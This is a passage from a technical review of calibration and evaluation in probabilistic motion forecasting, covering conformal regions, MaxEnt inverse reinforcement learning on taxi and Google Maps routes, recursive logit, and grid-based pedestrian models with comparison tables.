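The simplest repair is to fit a temperature $T$ on held-out trips, as for the margin-trained costs. This method is usually called temperature scaling, and *Calibrating Uncertainty Quantification of Multi-Modal LLMs using Grounding* (2025) describes it for classifiers. For paths, each new value of $T$ requires another backward pass. In the highway example, $T = 2.09$ turns the 99% and 1% forecasts into 90% and 10%, which removes all the miscalibration. No temperature improves the constant 50% forecast, since it has no resolution. With the doubled costs and the ten trips, the best temperature is about 2.15. It gives the three routes 56%, 35% and 9%, and raises the average log score from −1.027 to −0.904.

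For a linear MaxEnt model without a penalty on large weights, fitting $T$ on the training trips instead would always give $T = 1$. Dividing the rewards by $T$ is the same as dividing the weights by $T$, and the weights already maximise the likelihood of those trips. For the same reason, a temperature can't correct the 64% and 85% forecasts above.

More flexible repairs use more parameters. *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (2026) widens or narrows pedestrian forecasts by a separate factor for each future time step, fitted on 10% of the data held out from training and testing. Kılınç and colleagues compared three methods for adjusting the probability of a lane change. The best was isotonic regression, which can use any curve that never decreases to map forecast probabilities to new ones. It reduced ECE from 0.093 to 0.036 for one model and from 0.056 to 0.022 for the other,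 while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

This works well for a single event. But if a researcher separately adjusts the probabilities of River Road, Market Street and the ring road, they may no longer add up to one, and then they aren't a distribution over paths. Temperature scaling avoids this because it renormalises over all the paths.

### Conformal prediction regions

Conformal prediction sizes a region to give the desired coverage. The researcher makes predictions for $n$ held-out trips and measures how far each prediction was from the real position. For 95% coverage, the region around a new prediction extends to the $\lceil 0.95(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest of these distances. If the new trip is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that any ordering of them is equally likely, its distance is equally likely to take any rank among all $n+1$ distances. The region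 therefore contains the real position at least 95% of the time on average, however poor the model is.

*Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (Chugh and Dorn, 2026) applies this to five-second forecasts of cars on German highways. It used 685 calibration scenarios and a 95% target, so each region extended to the 652nd smallest distance, scaled by the model's own uncertainty. On 2,747 test scenarios, the regions of the two models contained the car 95.7% and 95.4% of the time. It's unclear how much correction the models needed, because a table gives their coverage before the correction as 67% and 62%, while a plot shows it close to the target. The correction was also made only for the 95% level. Averaged over 19 levels, the gap between stated and actual coverage was still 0.11 afterwards.

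Good coverage is weak evidence that a forecast is useful. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) compares three ways of building conformal regions for whole trajectories, and all three reach about 90% coverage. Yet on one pedestrian scene, the standard method's region has more than a billion times the volume of the region produced by the paper's own method. The space has 24 dimensions, so this corresponds to being about 2.5 times as wide in each dimension. In *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), a predictor that assumes constant speed and heading misses a turn completely. Its conformal region still contains the car, but only because the radius grows from about 1 metre after half a second to 27 metres after six seconds.

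The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. In the same driving experiment, only 55% of 1,000 random splits gave coverage of at least 90%. The shortfalls should mostly be small, since coverage typically varies by about one percentage point with 1,000 calibration examples.

Chugh and Dorn set a separate distance for each time step, so a car could be inside the region on 95% of trips at each step and still leave it at some point on far more than 5% of trips. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) deals with this by using the largest error over all time steps and all road users. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) finds larger errors in complex traffic, so it calibrates different kinds of scene separately. Otherwise, average coverage could be correct even if regions were too large on empty roads and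 too small at busy junctions.

Exchangeability fails when conditions change. At driving speeds unlike those in its calibration data, the zonotope method's 90% regions contained the vehicle 99.8% of the time. These regions were safe but much larger than necessary, and a different change could have made them too small. A robot that acts on its forecasts can cause such a change itself, because people respond to what it does. *Who Moved My Distribution?* therefore collects new calibration data each time the robot's behaviour changes.

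### Measured calibration of pedestrian forecasts

According to the survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), researchers have paid far less attention to calibration than to accuracy, and current systems are often too uncertain in familiar scenes and too confident in new ones.

Safaei trained a neural network to produce probability maps of where a pedestrian will be up to 4.8 seconds later. On test data from two standard datasets, the 90% regions at 4.8 seconds contained the person 93% of the time. The 50% regions contained the person 65% of the time on one dataset and 58% on the other, so the forecasts were slightly too wide. He then tried the model on video from a handheld phone.

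| Time ahead | 50% region | 80% region | 90% region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 s | 54% | 75% | 86% |
| 2.4 s | 41% | 65% | 79% |
| 4.8 s | 33% | 58% | 76% |

The forecasts were too narrow here, and more so at longer horizons. For pedestrians more than 15 metres away, the 90% regions contained only 43% of positions 4.8 seconds ahead. No one had recorded the pedestrians' true positions, so Safaei compared the forecasts with later measurements from the same tracking system. Some misses may therefore be tracking errors.

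In one of his comparisons on real data, the forecast with the higher likelihood was less well calibrated at the 90% level. On first-person recordings, the network alone had a log-likelihood of −2.86 at 4.8 seconds, and its 90% regions contained the person 84% of the time. Mixing in a broad constant-velocity forecast raised this coverage to 93%, but lowered the log-likelihood to −2.94 and more than doubled the area of the regions. At the 50% level, the network alone was better calibrated, with 48% coverage compared with 58% for the mixture.

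Recalibration can also change which model scores higher. On the phone video, the network's log-likelihood at 4.8 seconds was 0.47 higher than that of a simple constant-velocity model. After Safaei recalibrated both on separate clips, the simple model scored 0.05 higher, a difference well within the margin of error. The network's lead at 4.8 seconds therefore seems to have come mostly from the simple model's poor calibration on phone video. At 1.2 seconds the network kept a lead of 0.14, but that lead was no longer clear when he accounted for differences between clips.

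*Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell, 2026) tests models that forecast each future position as a two-dimensional bell curve. If the forecasts are calibrated, about 39%, 86% and 99% of real positions should fall within one, two and three standard deviations of the predicted mean. For Social-LSTM, a widely used neural network trained by maximizing likelihood, the averages over four pedestrian datasets were about 54%, 78% and 89%. Its forecasts therefore understated how often people would end up either very close to the predicted mean or far from it.

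The bell curve is a more likely cause of this pattern than the likelihood objective, which the group blames. That objective is the log score, a proper scoring rule, so a flexible enough model with enough data would end up calibrated. But if most errors are small and a few are very large, the best-fitting bell curve has this pattern. Small datasets probably made it worse, and the group acknowledges overfitting on one of them.

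To fix this, they trained directly for the right coverage as well as an accurate central prediction. They prefer this to conformal prediction, which needs extra data and doesn't improve the underlying forecast. Their training reduced Social-LSTM's average coverage error over 100 levels from 0.120 to 0.070. For a newer network, DSTIGCN, it reduced the error from 0.109 to 0.056, but the average distance between predicted and real positions rose from 0.56 to 1.11 metres, mainly because of one small dataset. Calibration was worse on scenes DSTIGCN had not seen in training, where the coverage error was 0.196 with the original training and 0.152 with theirs.

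They also gave the forecasts to a simulated robot crossing the recorded crowds. The new training improved calibration in 15 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. The robot reached its goal more often in 10 of the 16 and less often in 5, so better calibration helped overall, but not reliably.

### Few tests of reward-based models

All of these forecasters predict motion directly, without learning a reward. Models that learn a reward seem to be rarely tested for calibration, even though they produce the probabilities needed for such a test.

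*A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022) comes closest to checking calibration, but only on a single example. In that example, 59 recorded trips between one pair of endpoints followed 12 different paths. The paper compares the shares of the most common paths with their shares in 59 trips drawn from each model, and concludes that its reward-based model captures the distribution well. With 59 trips, the share of a path taken 30% of the time has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, and drawing the predicted trips at random adds the same amount of noise. Using the model's exact probabilities would have avoided this extra noise.

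Other studies report scores that combine calibration with resolution. Zhan, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Fatality-Aware Benchmark of Probabilistic Reaction Prediction*, turned costs learned by MaxEnt into probabilities for a set of possible manoeuvres at a highway ramp, and evaluated them with the Brier score. Wu, Ruenz and colleagues (2023), in *Goal-Oriented Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, learned reward maps for pedestrians, which raised the log-likelihood of their paths to −1.09 per step, from −1.48 with hand-designed maps. They also measured distance errors, how often predictions left the walkable area, and how well the model identified people who would stay on the pavement. None of these measures would show whether events forecast at 70% happened 70% of the time.

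Some papers use "calibration" to mean something weaker. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) evaluates "confidence calibration" on Waymo's driving data mainly by mean average precision, which depends on whether more confident predictions are more often right. Halving every confidence value would make a calibrated model uncalibrated but leave its mean average precision unchanged.

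## Tests on taxi routes and road networks

The best-known tests of reward-based forecasts use taxi trips in Pittsburgh. Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 3,000 hours and 100,000 miles of driving. GPS readings scatter around a car's true position, so the group used a particle filter to match them to a map of the city's roads. The filter simulates many cars on the road network and keeps the ones that best fit the readings.

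The group then cut the recordings into about 13,000 trips, treating a long enough stop as the end of a trip. This is difficult with taxis, because letting a passenger out can take no longer than waiting at a red light. If the procedure misses a drop-off, two trips become one that looks like a large detour. The group discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy. Removing cyclic trips probably made the test easier, since planning models give loops very little probability. They trained on a fifth of the remaining trips, about 1,850, and tested on the other 7,403.

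The 22 features are the miles driven, broken down by road type, speed and number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind. To make the learned costs easier to interpret, the group converted them to seconds by assuming a speed of 65 miles per hour on interstates. They also learned a fixed cost of 1.4 seconds for every road segment, which penalises paths made of many short roads.

Every model received the origin and destination of a test trip and had to predict the route between them.

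| Model | Average path match | Trips with at least 90% match | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | N/A |
| MMP | 75.29% | 46.56% | N/A |
| Action-based, most probable route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% | N/A |
| MaxEnt | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The group reports that MaxEnt's lead is statistically significant on every measure, though it is modest on path match. MaxEnt's best route covers 3.5 percentage points more of the driver's distance than MMP's, or about a third of a mile on a ten-mile trip. The two action-based rows use the same learned weights, and the lowest-cost route matches slightly better than the most probable one. Label bias can make these two routes differ.

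### What the log probabilities cover

The two probabilistic models differ more clearly in their log probabilities, with MaxEnt giving a typical path 2.9 times as much probability as the other does. But the paper is inconsistent about whether these figures are averages over the training set, as in its text, or results for withheld paths, as in the table's caption.

This probably matters little. By a standard approximation, fitting $k$ weights to $n$ independent trips raises the average training score above the expected test score by about $k/n$, which here is $22/1850 \approx 0.012$. Trips by the same driver resemble each other, so the true gap may be several times larger. It would still be small compared with the difference of 1.06 between the models, and it would raise both models' scores.

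The choice of paths could matter more. The group fitted MaxEnt over a restricted class of good paths, whereas the action-based model normalises at every junction and so gives some probability to every detour on the map. If the −6.85 also refers to the restricted class, MaxEnt spread its probability over fewer paths, which gives it an advantage in the comparison. Its whole lead of 1.06 would disappear if the class contained only 35% of the total probability of all paths under MaxEnt's own weights, because $e^{-1.06} \approx 0.35$.

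The paper doesn't give the size of the class. An appendix to *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* describes the 2008 approach as re-ranking a handful of candidate routes, but this is hard to reconcile with the score of −6.85. A MaxEnt model can give every path equal probability, so a fitted one should score at least as well on its training trips as equal probabilities would. Equal probabilities for five routes would score −1.61, which is far better. The set of paths must therefore have been much larger, roughly 940 or more for a typical trip.

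### Predicting the next turn

Scoring single turns avoids this problem because every model divides its probability among the same few moves at each junction. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart and colleagues used a withheld fifth of the taxi data to test predictions of 55,725 turns towards a known destination. They compared MaxEnt with Markov models, which look up what drivers did in the same situation before. One kind of Markov model defines the situation as the last few road segments the driver used. If that exact sequence never occurred in training, the model tries a shorter one.

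Ratliff and colleagues later tested action-based models. They appear to have used the same set of turns, since the results for the models included in both papers are identical.

| Model | Correct turns | Average log-likelihood per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 46.4% | −0.781 |
| Markov, last 2 segments | 86.0% | −0.319 |
| Markov, last 5 segments | 86.2% | −0.321 |
| Action-based, shared features | 88.8% | −0.319 |
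| Action-based, with a cost for each segment | 89.9% | −0.294 |
| MaxEnt, with a cost for each segment | 91.0% | −0.240 |
| Action-based, with segment costs and trip history | 91.9% | −0.226 |
| MaxEnt, with segment costs and context | 93.2% | −0.201 |

Both papers describe the best Markov model as 86.2% correct with a log-likelihood of −0.319, but the two figures come from different models. MaxEnt with context makes about half as many mistakes as either of them. The context is the time of day, the day of the week, and traffic reports collected every 15 minutes. Including it raises accuracy by 2.2 percentage points and log-likelihood by 0.039.

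The Markov models lacked data for rare situations. Extending the history from 5 segments to 100 lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 85.1% and log-likelihood from −0.321 to −0.356, even though the longer history contains more information. MaxEnt can use the exact destination without this loss in performance, because it learns one set of costs from all trips and uses them to compute the turn probabilities for any destination.

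The Markov model with two segments of history and the simplest action-based model have the same log-likelihood, −0.319, although the Markov model predicts 86.0% of turns correctly and the action-based model 88.8%, a difference of more than 1,500 turns over the whole test. The action-based model must lose its advantage through the probabilities it assigns. For example, if both models give 93% to the correct turn whenever they predict it, their scores are equal if the Markov model typically gives 16% to the driver's actual turn when it is wrong, and the action-based model only 10%. The action-based model could also be less confident when it is right. Ratliff and colleagues don't report which of these happened, but a reliability diagram would show it. The action-based model is better for a device that only displays the predicted turn, but it may not be better for one that has to weigh the risk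 of an unexpected turn.

Ratliff and colleagues improved the action-based model with two features of the trip so far: whether the driver had already used a road segment, and whether the segment led back to a junction the driver had already passed. A standard MDP can use these features only if each state includes the recent past. Including five segments in each state instead of one increases the number of states from 315,704 to more than 23 million. The group therefore kept the small MDP for planning ahead and added the history features only to the choice at the current junction. This removed roughly 18% of the errors.

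The table also compares MaxEnt with the action-based model more cleanly than the 2008 paper does. With a cost for each segment and no context or trip history, MaxEnt scores −0.240 and the action-based model −0.294. The withheld data contain about 1,880 routes, averaging about 30 scored turns each, so the difference of 0.054 per turn comes to about 1.6 per route. MaxEnt's advantage in likelihood on these drivers therefore does not seem to depend on the restricted class of paths.

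### From turns to whole routes

A turn test restarts from the driver's real position after every decision, so an early mistake doesn't affect later predictions. In route prediction, an early mistake can throw off the rest of the route. The Markov models predicted about 85% of turns correctly, but the most probable route under the best destination-based version covered only 62.5% of the real distance. The fastest route covered 72.5%. The Markov models had too few past trips to handle new pairs of endpoints, whereas travel times are available for the whole map.

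MaxEnt covered 82.6% of the distance in this test and matched at least 90% of the route on 61.0% of trips. The plainer model in the 2008 paper scored 78.79% and 52.98% on the same measures. The fastest route scored almost the same in both papers, so the test trips were probably about equally difficult. The improvement could come from the context features, the separate cost for each segment or four times as much training data, and neither paper separates these causes. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* gives no log-likelihood for whole routes.

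### Inferring the destination

A driver who knows the way often doesn't enter a destination. Bayes' rule makes it possible to infer one from the first part of the trip. If the driver has travelled from $A$ to $B$, the probability of destination $d$ is

$$P(d \mid A \to B) \;\propto\; P(d)\,\frac{Z_{B\to d}}{Z_{A\to d}}$$

Here $P(d)$ is the probability of the destination before the trip begins, and $Z_{A\to d}$ is the partition function for paths from $A$ to $d$. The reward of the stretch already driven is the same for every destination, so it cancels. The ratio of partition functions measures progress toward $d$. It is high if the driver is now much closer to $d$, as measured by reward, and low if the driver has moved away from it.

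In the earlier example of a driver who can get to work over the bridge or by the ring road, $Z$ is 0.641 from home and 0.974 from the far end of the bridge, a ratio of 1.52. The driver might instead be going to a gym, which has a direct cost of 1 from home and 2.5 from the far end of the bridge. Since crossing the bridge has a cost of 0.5, $Z$ for the gym is $e^{-1} + e^{-3} = 0.418$ from home and $e^{-2.5} = 0.082$ after the bridge, a ratio of 0.20. Crossing the bridge therefore raises the probability of work to 89% if the two destinations were equally likely beforehand, and to 72% if gym trips are three times as common.

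Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the same effect with five destinations around Pittsburgh. Heading west would be a very inefficient way to reach any of the three eastern destinations, so once a driver has done so, almost all the probability goes to the two western ones. The path so far hardly distinguishes those two, so the split between them depends mainly on how often drivers went to each before.

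In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart and colleagues tested destination inference on 1,881 withheld trips. Each model had to name one point rather than choose from a short list of destinations, and its error was the distance from that point to the true destination. They compared MaxEnt with a destination-based Markov model and with Predestination, an earlier system that divides the map into cells and assumes that drivers move efficiently towards their goal. The table gives the average error in kilometres.

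| Share of trip observed | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov, 10 × 10 grid | 9.31 | 8.50 | 7.91 | 7.58 | 7.09 | 6.74 |
| Predestination, 40 × 40 grid, mean | 7.74 | 7.53 | 5.77 | 4.83 | 4.12 | 3.79 |
| MaxEnt, most probable destination | 11.18 | 8.63 | 6.63 | 5.44 | 3.99 | 3.13 |
| MaxEnt, posterior mean | 6.70 | 5.81 | 5.01 | 4.70 | 3.98 | 3.32 |

After a tenth of the trip, MaxEnt's most probable destination is off by 11.18 km on average, worse than the Markov model. The posterior mean, which averages the locations of all possible destinations weighted by their probabilities, is off by 6.70 km. Both estimates use the same probabilities, so the 40% reduction in error comes from using the whole distribution instead of only the most probable destination.

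An example shows why this helps when the error is a distance. Suppose three destinations lie along one road, at 0, 10 and 12 km, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. Predicting the most probable destination gives an expected error of 6.6 km. Predicting the mean position, 6.6 km along the road, reduces the expected error to 5.3 km, even though the mean isn't one of the destinations. The median, at 10 km, gives the lowest expected error, 4.6 km. A forecaster with only a single best guess can't calculate the mean or the median.

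Late in the trip, the most probable destination is a better prediction than the mean, with an error of 3.13 km against 3.32 km after 90% of the route. By then one destination is often nearly certain, but the others still pull the mean away from it. MaxEnt's overall advantage is also smaller at that stage. With a finer grid, Predestination had an error of 4.46 km after 60% of the trip, slightly lower than MaxEnt's. The group did not score the destination probabilities, so this test shows that they were useful but not whether they were calibrated.

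### The same model in transport research

Fosgerau and colleagues introduced recursive logit, the transport model with the same formula as MaxEnt, in 2013. It models a trip as a sequence of choices about the next road. According to *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026), this means it doesn't need a list of candidate paths in advance, as older route-choice models do.

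In recursive logit, the driver at state $s$ chooses the next state $s'$ with probability

$$P(s' \mid s) \;=\; e^{\,v(s' \mid s) + V(s') - V(s)}$$

when the random part of utility has a scale of 1. Here $v$ is the utility of the next road, and $V$, the expected utility of the rest of the trip, is the same as MaxEnt's soft value. When we multiply the choices along a path, each intermediate $V$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first remains:

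$$P(\text{path}) \;=\; e^{\,v(\text{path}) - V(\text{origin})}$$

Since $e^{V(\text{origin})}$ is the partition function, this is the MaxEnt formula. For Market Street, it gives $e^{-1.5 + 0.445} = 0.348$, as before.

Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, review both traditions and confirm that they share this recursion under stated assumptions. IRL researchers mostly use it to reproduce or predict behaviour, while transport researchers also want to estimate the value of a saved minute or forecast the effect of a new toll. Tran and colleagues warn that a reward that reproduces current behaviour may not support such forecasts.

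The shared mathematics also brings shared difficulties. According to *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models* (2025), a central obstacle to maximising the likelihood is that $V$ has no explicit formula. Each new set of weights requires solving a separate recursion for every destination.

Recursive logit gives every path some probability, including paths that no driver could complete. *Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis* excludes any path that uses more of a resource than a set limit, such as the charge in an electric car's battery. A driver's options at a junction then depend on the route taken to reach it, because a long approach may leave only enough charge for the more economical road to the destination. The model therefore adds the amount used so far to each state. This makes the next choice depend only on the current state again, but it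 increases the number of states.

The constrained model is equivalent to an ordinary logit over the feasible paths, so it normalises over a smaller set. If the excluded paths really are impossible, a higher held-out likelihood reflects a real improvement. But if a driver recharges somewhere the map doesn't show, the recorded trip may exceed the limit and receive a probability of zero. A fair comparison with ordinary recursive logit must include that trip.

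### Overlapping routes

To keep nearly identical routes from each counting in full, *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduces what amounts to a separate temperature $\mu(s)$ for each state:

$$V(s) \;=\; \mu(s)\,\log \sum_{a} \exp\!\left(\frac{\text{reward}(s,a) + V(s')}{\mu(s)}\right)$$

The paper gives an example with three routes, each with a total cost of 5. Two of them share a first stretch with a cost of 4, then split into separate stretches with a cost of 1 each. The third doesn't overlap with them. With all temperatures at 1, each route has a probability of one third. If the temperature at the split is lowered to 0.5, the third route's probability rises to 41% and the other two fall to 29% each. As that temperature approaches zero, the probabilities approach 50%, 25% and 25%, which is reasonable if drivers barely distinguish the two overlapping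 routes. Nested recursive logit, an extension of the transport model, also allows different scales in different places.

The paper tested this idea on 1,832 taxi trips over a network of 7,288 road segments. The reward used four features, including travel time and left turns. The temperature at each state depended on the number of roads leading in and out and on a measure of how much the routes through it overlap. The training set contained 80% of the trips.

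On the remaining trips (about 366), total log-likelihood rose from −566.4 to −523.4, a gain of about 0.12 per trip. Path match rose from 87.6% to 89.3%, and the share of trips with at least 90% match rose from 63.5% to 67.1%. That last improvement is about 13 trips, which could easily be chance. The likelihood difference of 43 is stronger evidence, although the paper gives no standard errors.

A second experiment shows that models with the same path match can differ widely in likelihood. In a simulated 5 × 5 grid, an agent tried to reach the opposite corner, and each move went as intended 80% of the time. The models learned from 160 paths and predicted 40 others. The generalised and ordinary models had the same most likely path, so path match was 87.8% for both. But total log-likelihood was −241.9 for the generalised model and −533.1 for the ordinary one, and the probability of the most likely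 path was 8.0% and 0.0%, respectively.

The cause of this difference is unclear. The simulated agent followed an optimal policy, and the ordinary model had a separate reward for every cell, so that model should also have been able to concentrate its forecasts by learning larger rewards. Some of the gap may therefore come from the fitting procedure rather than from a limit of the ordinary model.

### A second city of taxis

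Snoswell and colleagues tested their exact MaxEnt algorithm on taxi trips from Porto, Portugal. The full dataset has over 1.7 million GPS recordings from 442 taxis. They removed short, incomplete or cyclic trips, trips that went more than 15 km from the city, and trips that a particle filter could not match to the map. This left 19,359 trips on a network of 292,604 road segments. The models used 14 features for road type, speed limit, number of lanes and tolls. The models were trained on 13,551 trips and then predicted the other 5,808.

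The group measured path match and the distance between the feature totals of the predicted and real routes. The exact algorithm did better on both measures than the 2008 algorithm and than always choosing the shortest route. The group did not report held-out log-likelihood for Porto. They found a large likelihood gain on the icy grid, but they measured it on the training demonstrations, so neither experiment shows how much the exact algorithm improves probabilities for new trips.

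The poor result for the 2008 algorithm is surprising. On path match, it did about ten times worse than the shortest route and about as badly as a model with random weights. The flaw that Snoswell and colleagues identified in the algorithm concerns actions with random results, but each turn on the Porto map always leads to the same road. MaxEnt comfortably beat the fastest route on very similar data from Pittsburgh.

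A difference in implementation may explain this. The algorithm printed in the 2008 paper starts its backward pass with $Z = 1$ without limiting this to the destination, while the version in *Navigate Like a Cabbie* sets $Z = 1$ at the destination and 0 everywhere else. A program that follows the first version literally would count paths that never reach the destination. If the Porto test used such a program, its result is a reason to be careful with the printed algorithm, but it is not evidence against the MaxEnt model or the Pittsburgh results.

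### Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues ran the largest test, training models on 110 million routes and validating them on 10 million. All the routes came from people navigating with Google Maps, so the models partly learned which of Google's earlier suggestions people accept. The group split two weeks of data by date, so the validation trips were new, but many probably used roads that also appeared in the training data.

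The comparison covered nine metropolitan areas and about 360,000 validation trips. The main measure was accuracy, the share of trips on which a method's best route exactly matched the real one. This measure suits a service that has to display one route.

The table gives the results for driving, with average log-likelihoods in brackets. The linear reward uses properties such as travel time and road type. The segment reward has a separate parameter for every road segment, and the model in the last column adds a neural network to the segment reward.

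| Method | Linear reward | Segment reward | Neural network and segment reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 42.4% (none) | 48.5% (none) | 46.8% (none) |
| Action-based | 45.2% (−3.93) | 49.0% (−26.84) | 49.9% (−2.97) |
| MaxEnt | 45.2% (−4.44) | 49.2% (−26.75) | 50.1% (−2.89) |
| Receding horizon | 45.5% (−3.93) | 49.3% (−26.75) | 50.3% (−2.88) |

The group's receding-horizon method uses soft probabilities for a set number of steps, then a single best path for the rest of the route. With zero soft steps it is equivalent to a margin method, with one step to the action-based model, and with unlimited steps to MaxEnt. With a linear reward, ten steps gave the best accuracy and trained 70% faster than MaxEnt. The group suggests that people may plan similarly, comparing many nearby options and approximating the rest of the trip. But the probabilistic methods differ by only a few tenths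 of a percentage point. In the last column, the lead over MaxEnt has a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

The type of reward mattered more than the method. Giving each segment its own parameter raised the accuracy of the margin method by six points, taking it well above MaxEnt with a linear reward. Some of these parameters correct mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned a large positive reward for that segment that cancelled the error. This improved the predictions, but the learned reward reflects the map error more than drivers' preferences.

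The segment reward alone gives higher accuracy than the linear reward but much lower likelihood. With the segment reward, MaxEnt matches 49.2% of routes exactly, compared with 45.2% for the linear reward, but its log-likelihood falls from −4.44 to −26.75. A typical route has a probability of about 1 in 85 under the linear reward and about 1 in 400 billion under the segment reward. The action-based and receding-horizon methods show the same pattern.

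The paper doesn't explain the collapse. The forecasts may have been much too spread out, or so confident that the trips they got wrong incurred very large losses. The group tried three temperatures for MaxEnt and the action-based model, but doesn't say whether it chose among them by accuracy or by likelihood. Fitting a new temperature on separate trips would show how much of the loss came from the overall spread of the forecasts, and it wouldn't change which route each model ranks best.

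The results also complicate the Pittsburgh finding that MaxEnt predicts better than the action-based model. With a linear reward, the action-based model has a higher log-likelihood for driving than MaxEnt (−3.93 against −4.44), though the two models' accuracies are almost identical. The action-based model has the higher likelihood in five of the eight comparisons, which cover four types of reward for cars and two-wheelers.

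Part of the reason may be that MaxEnt is harder to train at this scale. Barnes and colleagues saw sudden jumps in its training loss when rewards approached zero. They put the exponentiated rewards of all moves between segments, excluding the destination, into a matrix and proved that the loss is finite when its largest eigenvalue is below 1 and infinite when it is above 1. If every segment leads to three others at the same cost, this gives the threshold of $\log 3$ found earlier. Careful starting values and small training steps controlled the problem. Neither the action-based nor the receding-horizon method has this problem.

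For worldwide use, the group trained the receding-horizon method with the combined reward. Training took 1.4 years of processor time, spread over a cluster. The method matched 49.6% of car routes exactly, compared with 42.8% for travel time with hand-tuned penalties. Its average log-likelihood was −8.19, which isn't directly comparable to the −2.88 from the nine metropolitan areas because the trips and road networks differ. The paper gives no worldwide likelihood for any other method.

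Barnes and colleagues also tested models outside their training regions. A model trained in Barcelona was 9.1% less accurate in Syracuse, New York, than one trained there, but the Syracuse model was only 0.2% less accurate in Barcelona than the local model. Testing each model only on held-out trips from its own city would not have revealed this difference. The researchers attribute the losses to local preferences, though differences in roads and map quality could also cause them.

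## Tests on pedestrian motion

Pedestrians can head in any direction across open ground, whereas drivers choose among a few roads, so researchers usually apply MaxEnt to pedestrians by dividing the ground into small square cells. Each cell is a state, and at each step the person moves to one of the eight neighbouring cells or stays put. The reward of a cell depends on what is in or near it, such as a wall, a parked car or a patch of grass. The backward and forward passes then work as they do on a road map.

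Predicting pedestrian motion on a grid raises some difficulties that are less serious for taxi routes. A cell records a person's position but not their speed or direction. The destination is usually unknown and can be almost anywhere on the floor. People crossing the same space also react to one another.

Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009), in *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, assumed that people walk efficiently towards a destination and learned from recorded walks how strongly people avoid different surroundings. They used the forecasts to plan paths for a robot, balancing the time it needs to reach its goal against the disruption it causes to people. Carnegie Mellon University reports on its page for this line of work that the predictions beat typical linear models. If these models extend a person's current motion in a straight line, they are a modest baseline indoors, where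 furniture often blocks that line.

The group also reports that the learned costs carry over to rearranged rooms and to different ones. They can carry over because they are attached to features instead of places. If someone moves a table, the programmer recomputes the features and runs the planner again with the same weights. The destination probabilities transfer less well. If someone moves the coffee machine, people will walk to a different part of the room, and the cost of walking near tables does not help predict that.

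### Momentum

People seldom change direction without a reason, but a basic grid model cannot represent this. Suppose a person crosses an empty floor to a cell 30 cells east and 10 cells north, and the reward depends only on path length. Every shortest path has 20 moves east and 10 diagonal moves, in any order, so there are about 30 million of them. MaxEnt gives them all the same probability, including those that switch between the two moves at random. Even if the model gave no probability to longer paths, its loss would be 17.2 for the whole walk, or 0.57 per step.

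Adding a penalty of 4 for every change of direction raises the probability of walking diagonally first and then straight on, among the shortest paths, from 1 in 30 million to 38%. If the person takes that path, the loss falls to about 0.03 per step.

A change of direction depends on the previous move, which the state doesn't include. A room of 10 by 10 metres has about 4,400 cells if each is 15 cm wide. Adding the last move to the state multiplies this by eight, to about 36,000 states, and adding the last two moves gives about 284,000. Adding only the last move isn't enough, because a straight walk at 20 degrees to the grid alternates between two kinds of move, and a penalty on the latest change of direction would treat it as constant turning.

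In an office, Ratliff and colleagues tested a solution that needs less computation. As in their taxi experiment, they added the history only to the choice of the current move. A laser tracker recorded people's paths, and the group mapped the room in 15 cm cells. The cost features were the presence of an object and several blurred versions of the laser map, which let the cost vary with distance from walls and furniture. The history features were a series of angles between the current move and earlier ones.

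They trained one model with the angles and one without on 20 paths, then scored both on 20 others. The validation loss was substantially lower with the angles, although the paper plots the two curves without giving their values. The sample is also smaller than the number of moves suggests. A 10-metre walk crosses at least 67 cells of this size, so 20 such walks give well over a thousand scored moves but only 20 decisions about where to go.

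The model also ignores momentum when it plans ahead. It penalizes only the present turn so, for instance, it treats someone walking quickly past a doorway as free to turn sharply into it two steps later.

### Pedestrians in car parks

Kitani and colleagues used a camera instead of a laser. Their data are 92 surveillance videos, 56 from scene A and 36 from scene B, in which people walk to a car, leave a car or pass through. An image classifier estimated the probability that each part of the ground belonged to each of nine classes, including grass, pavement, kerb, building and car. The group used each probability as a feature, along with three measures of distance to the object. They trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest.

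In the main test, the MaxEnt model received the start and destination of each walk. The group compared it with two simpler models. A one-step model predicted each move from the features of the neighbouring cells, and a motion model used counts of the moves people had made from the same cell in training. The table shows the loss per step, where lower is better, and the last column converts the losses to probabilities.

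| Model | Mean loss per step | Typical probability of the move taken |
|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt | 1.594 | 20.3% |
| One-step model | 1.935 | 14.4% |
| Motion model | 2.152 | 11.6% |
| Random walk | 2.197 | 11.1% |

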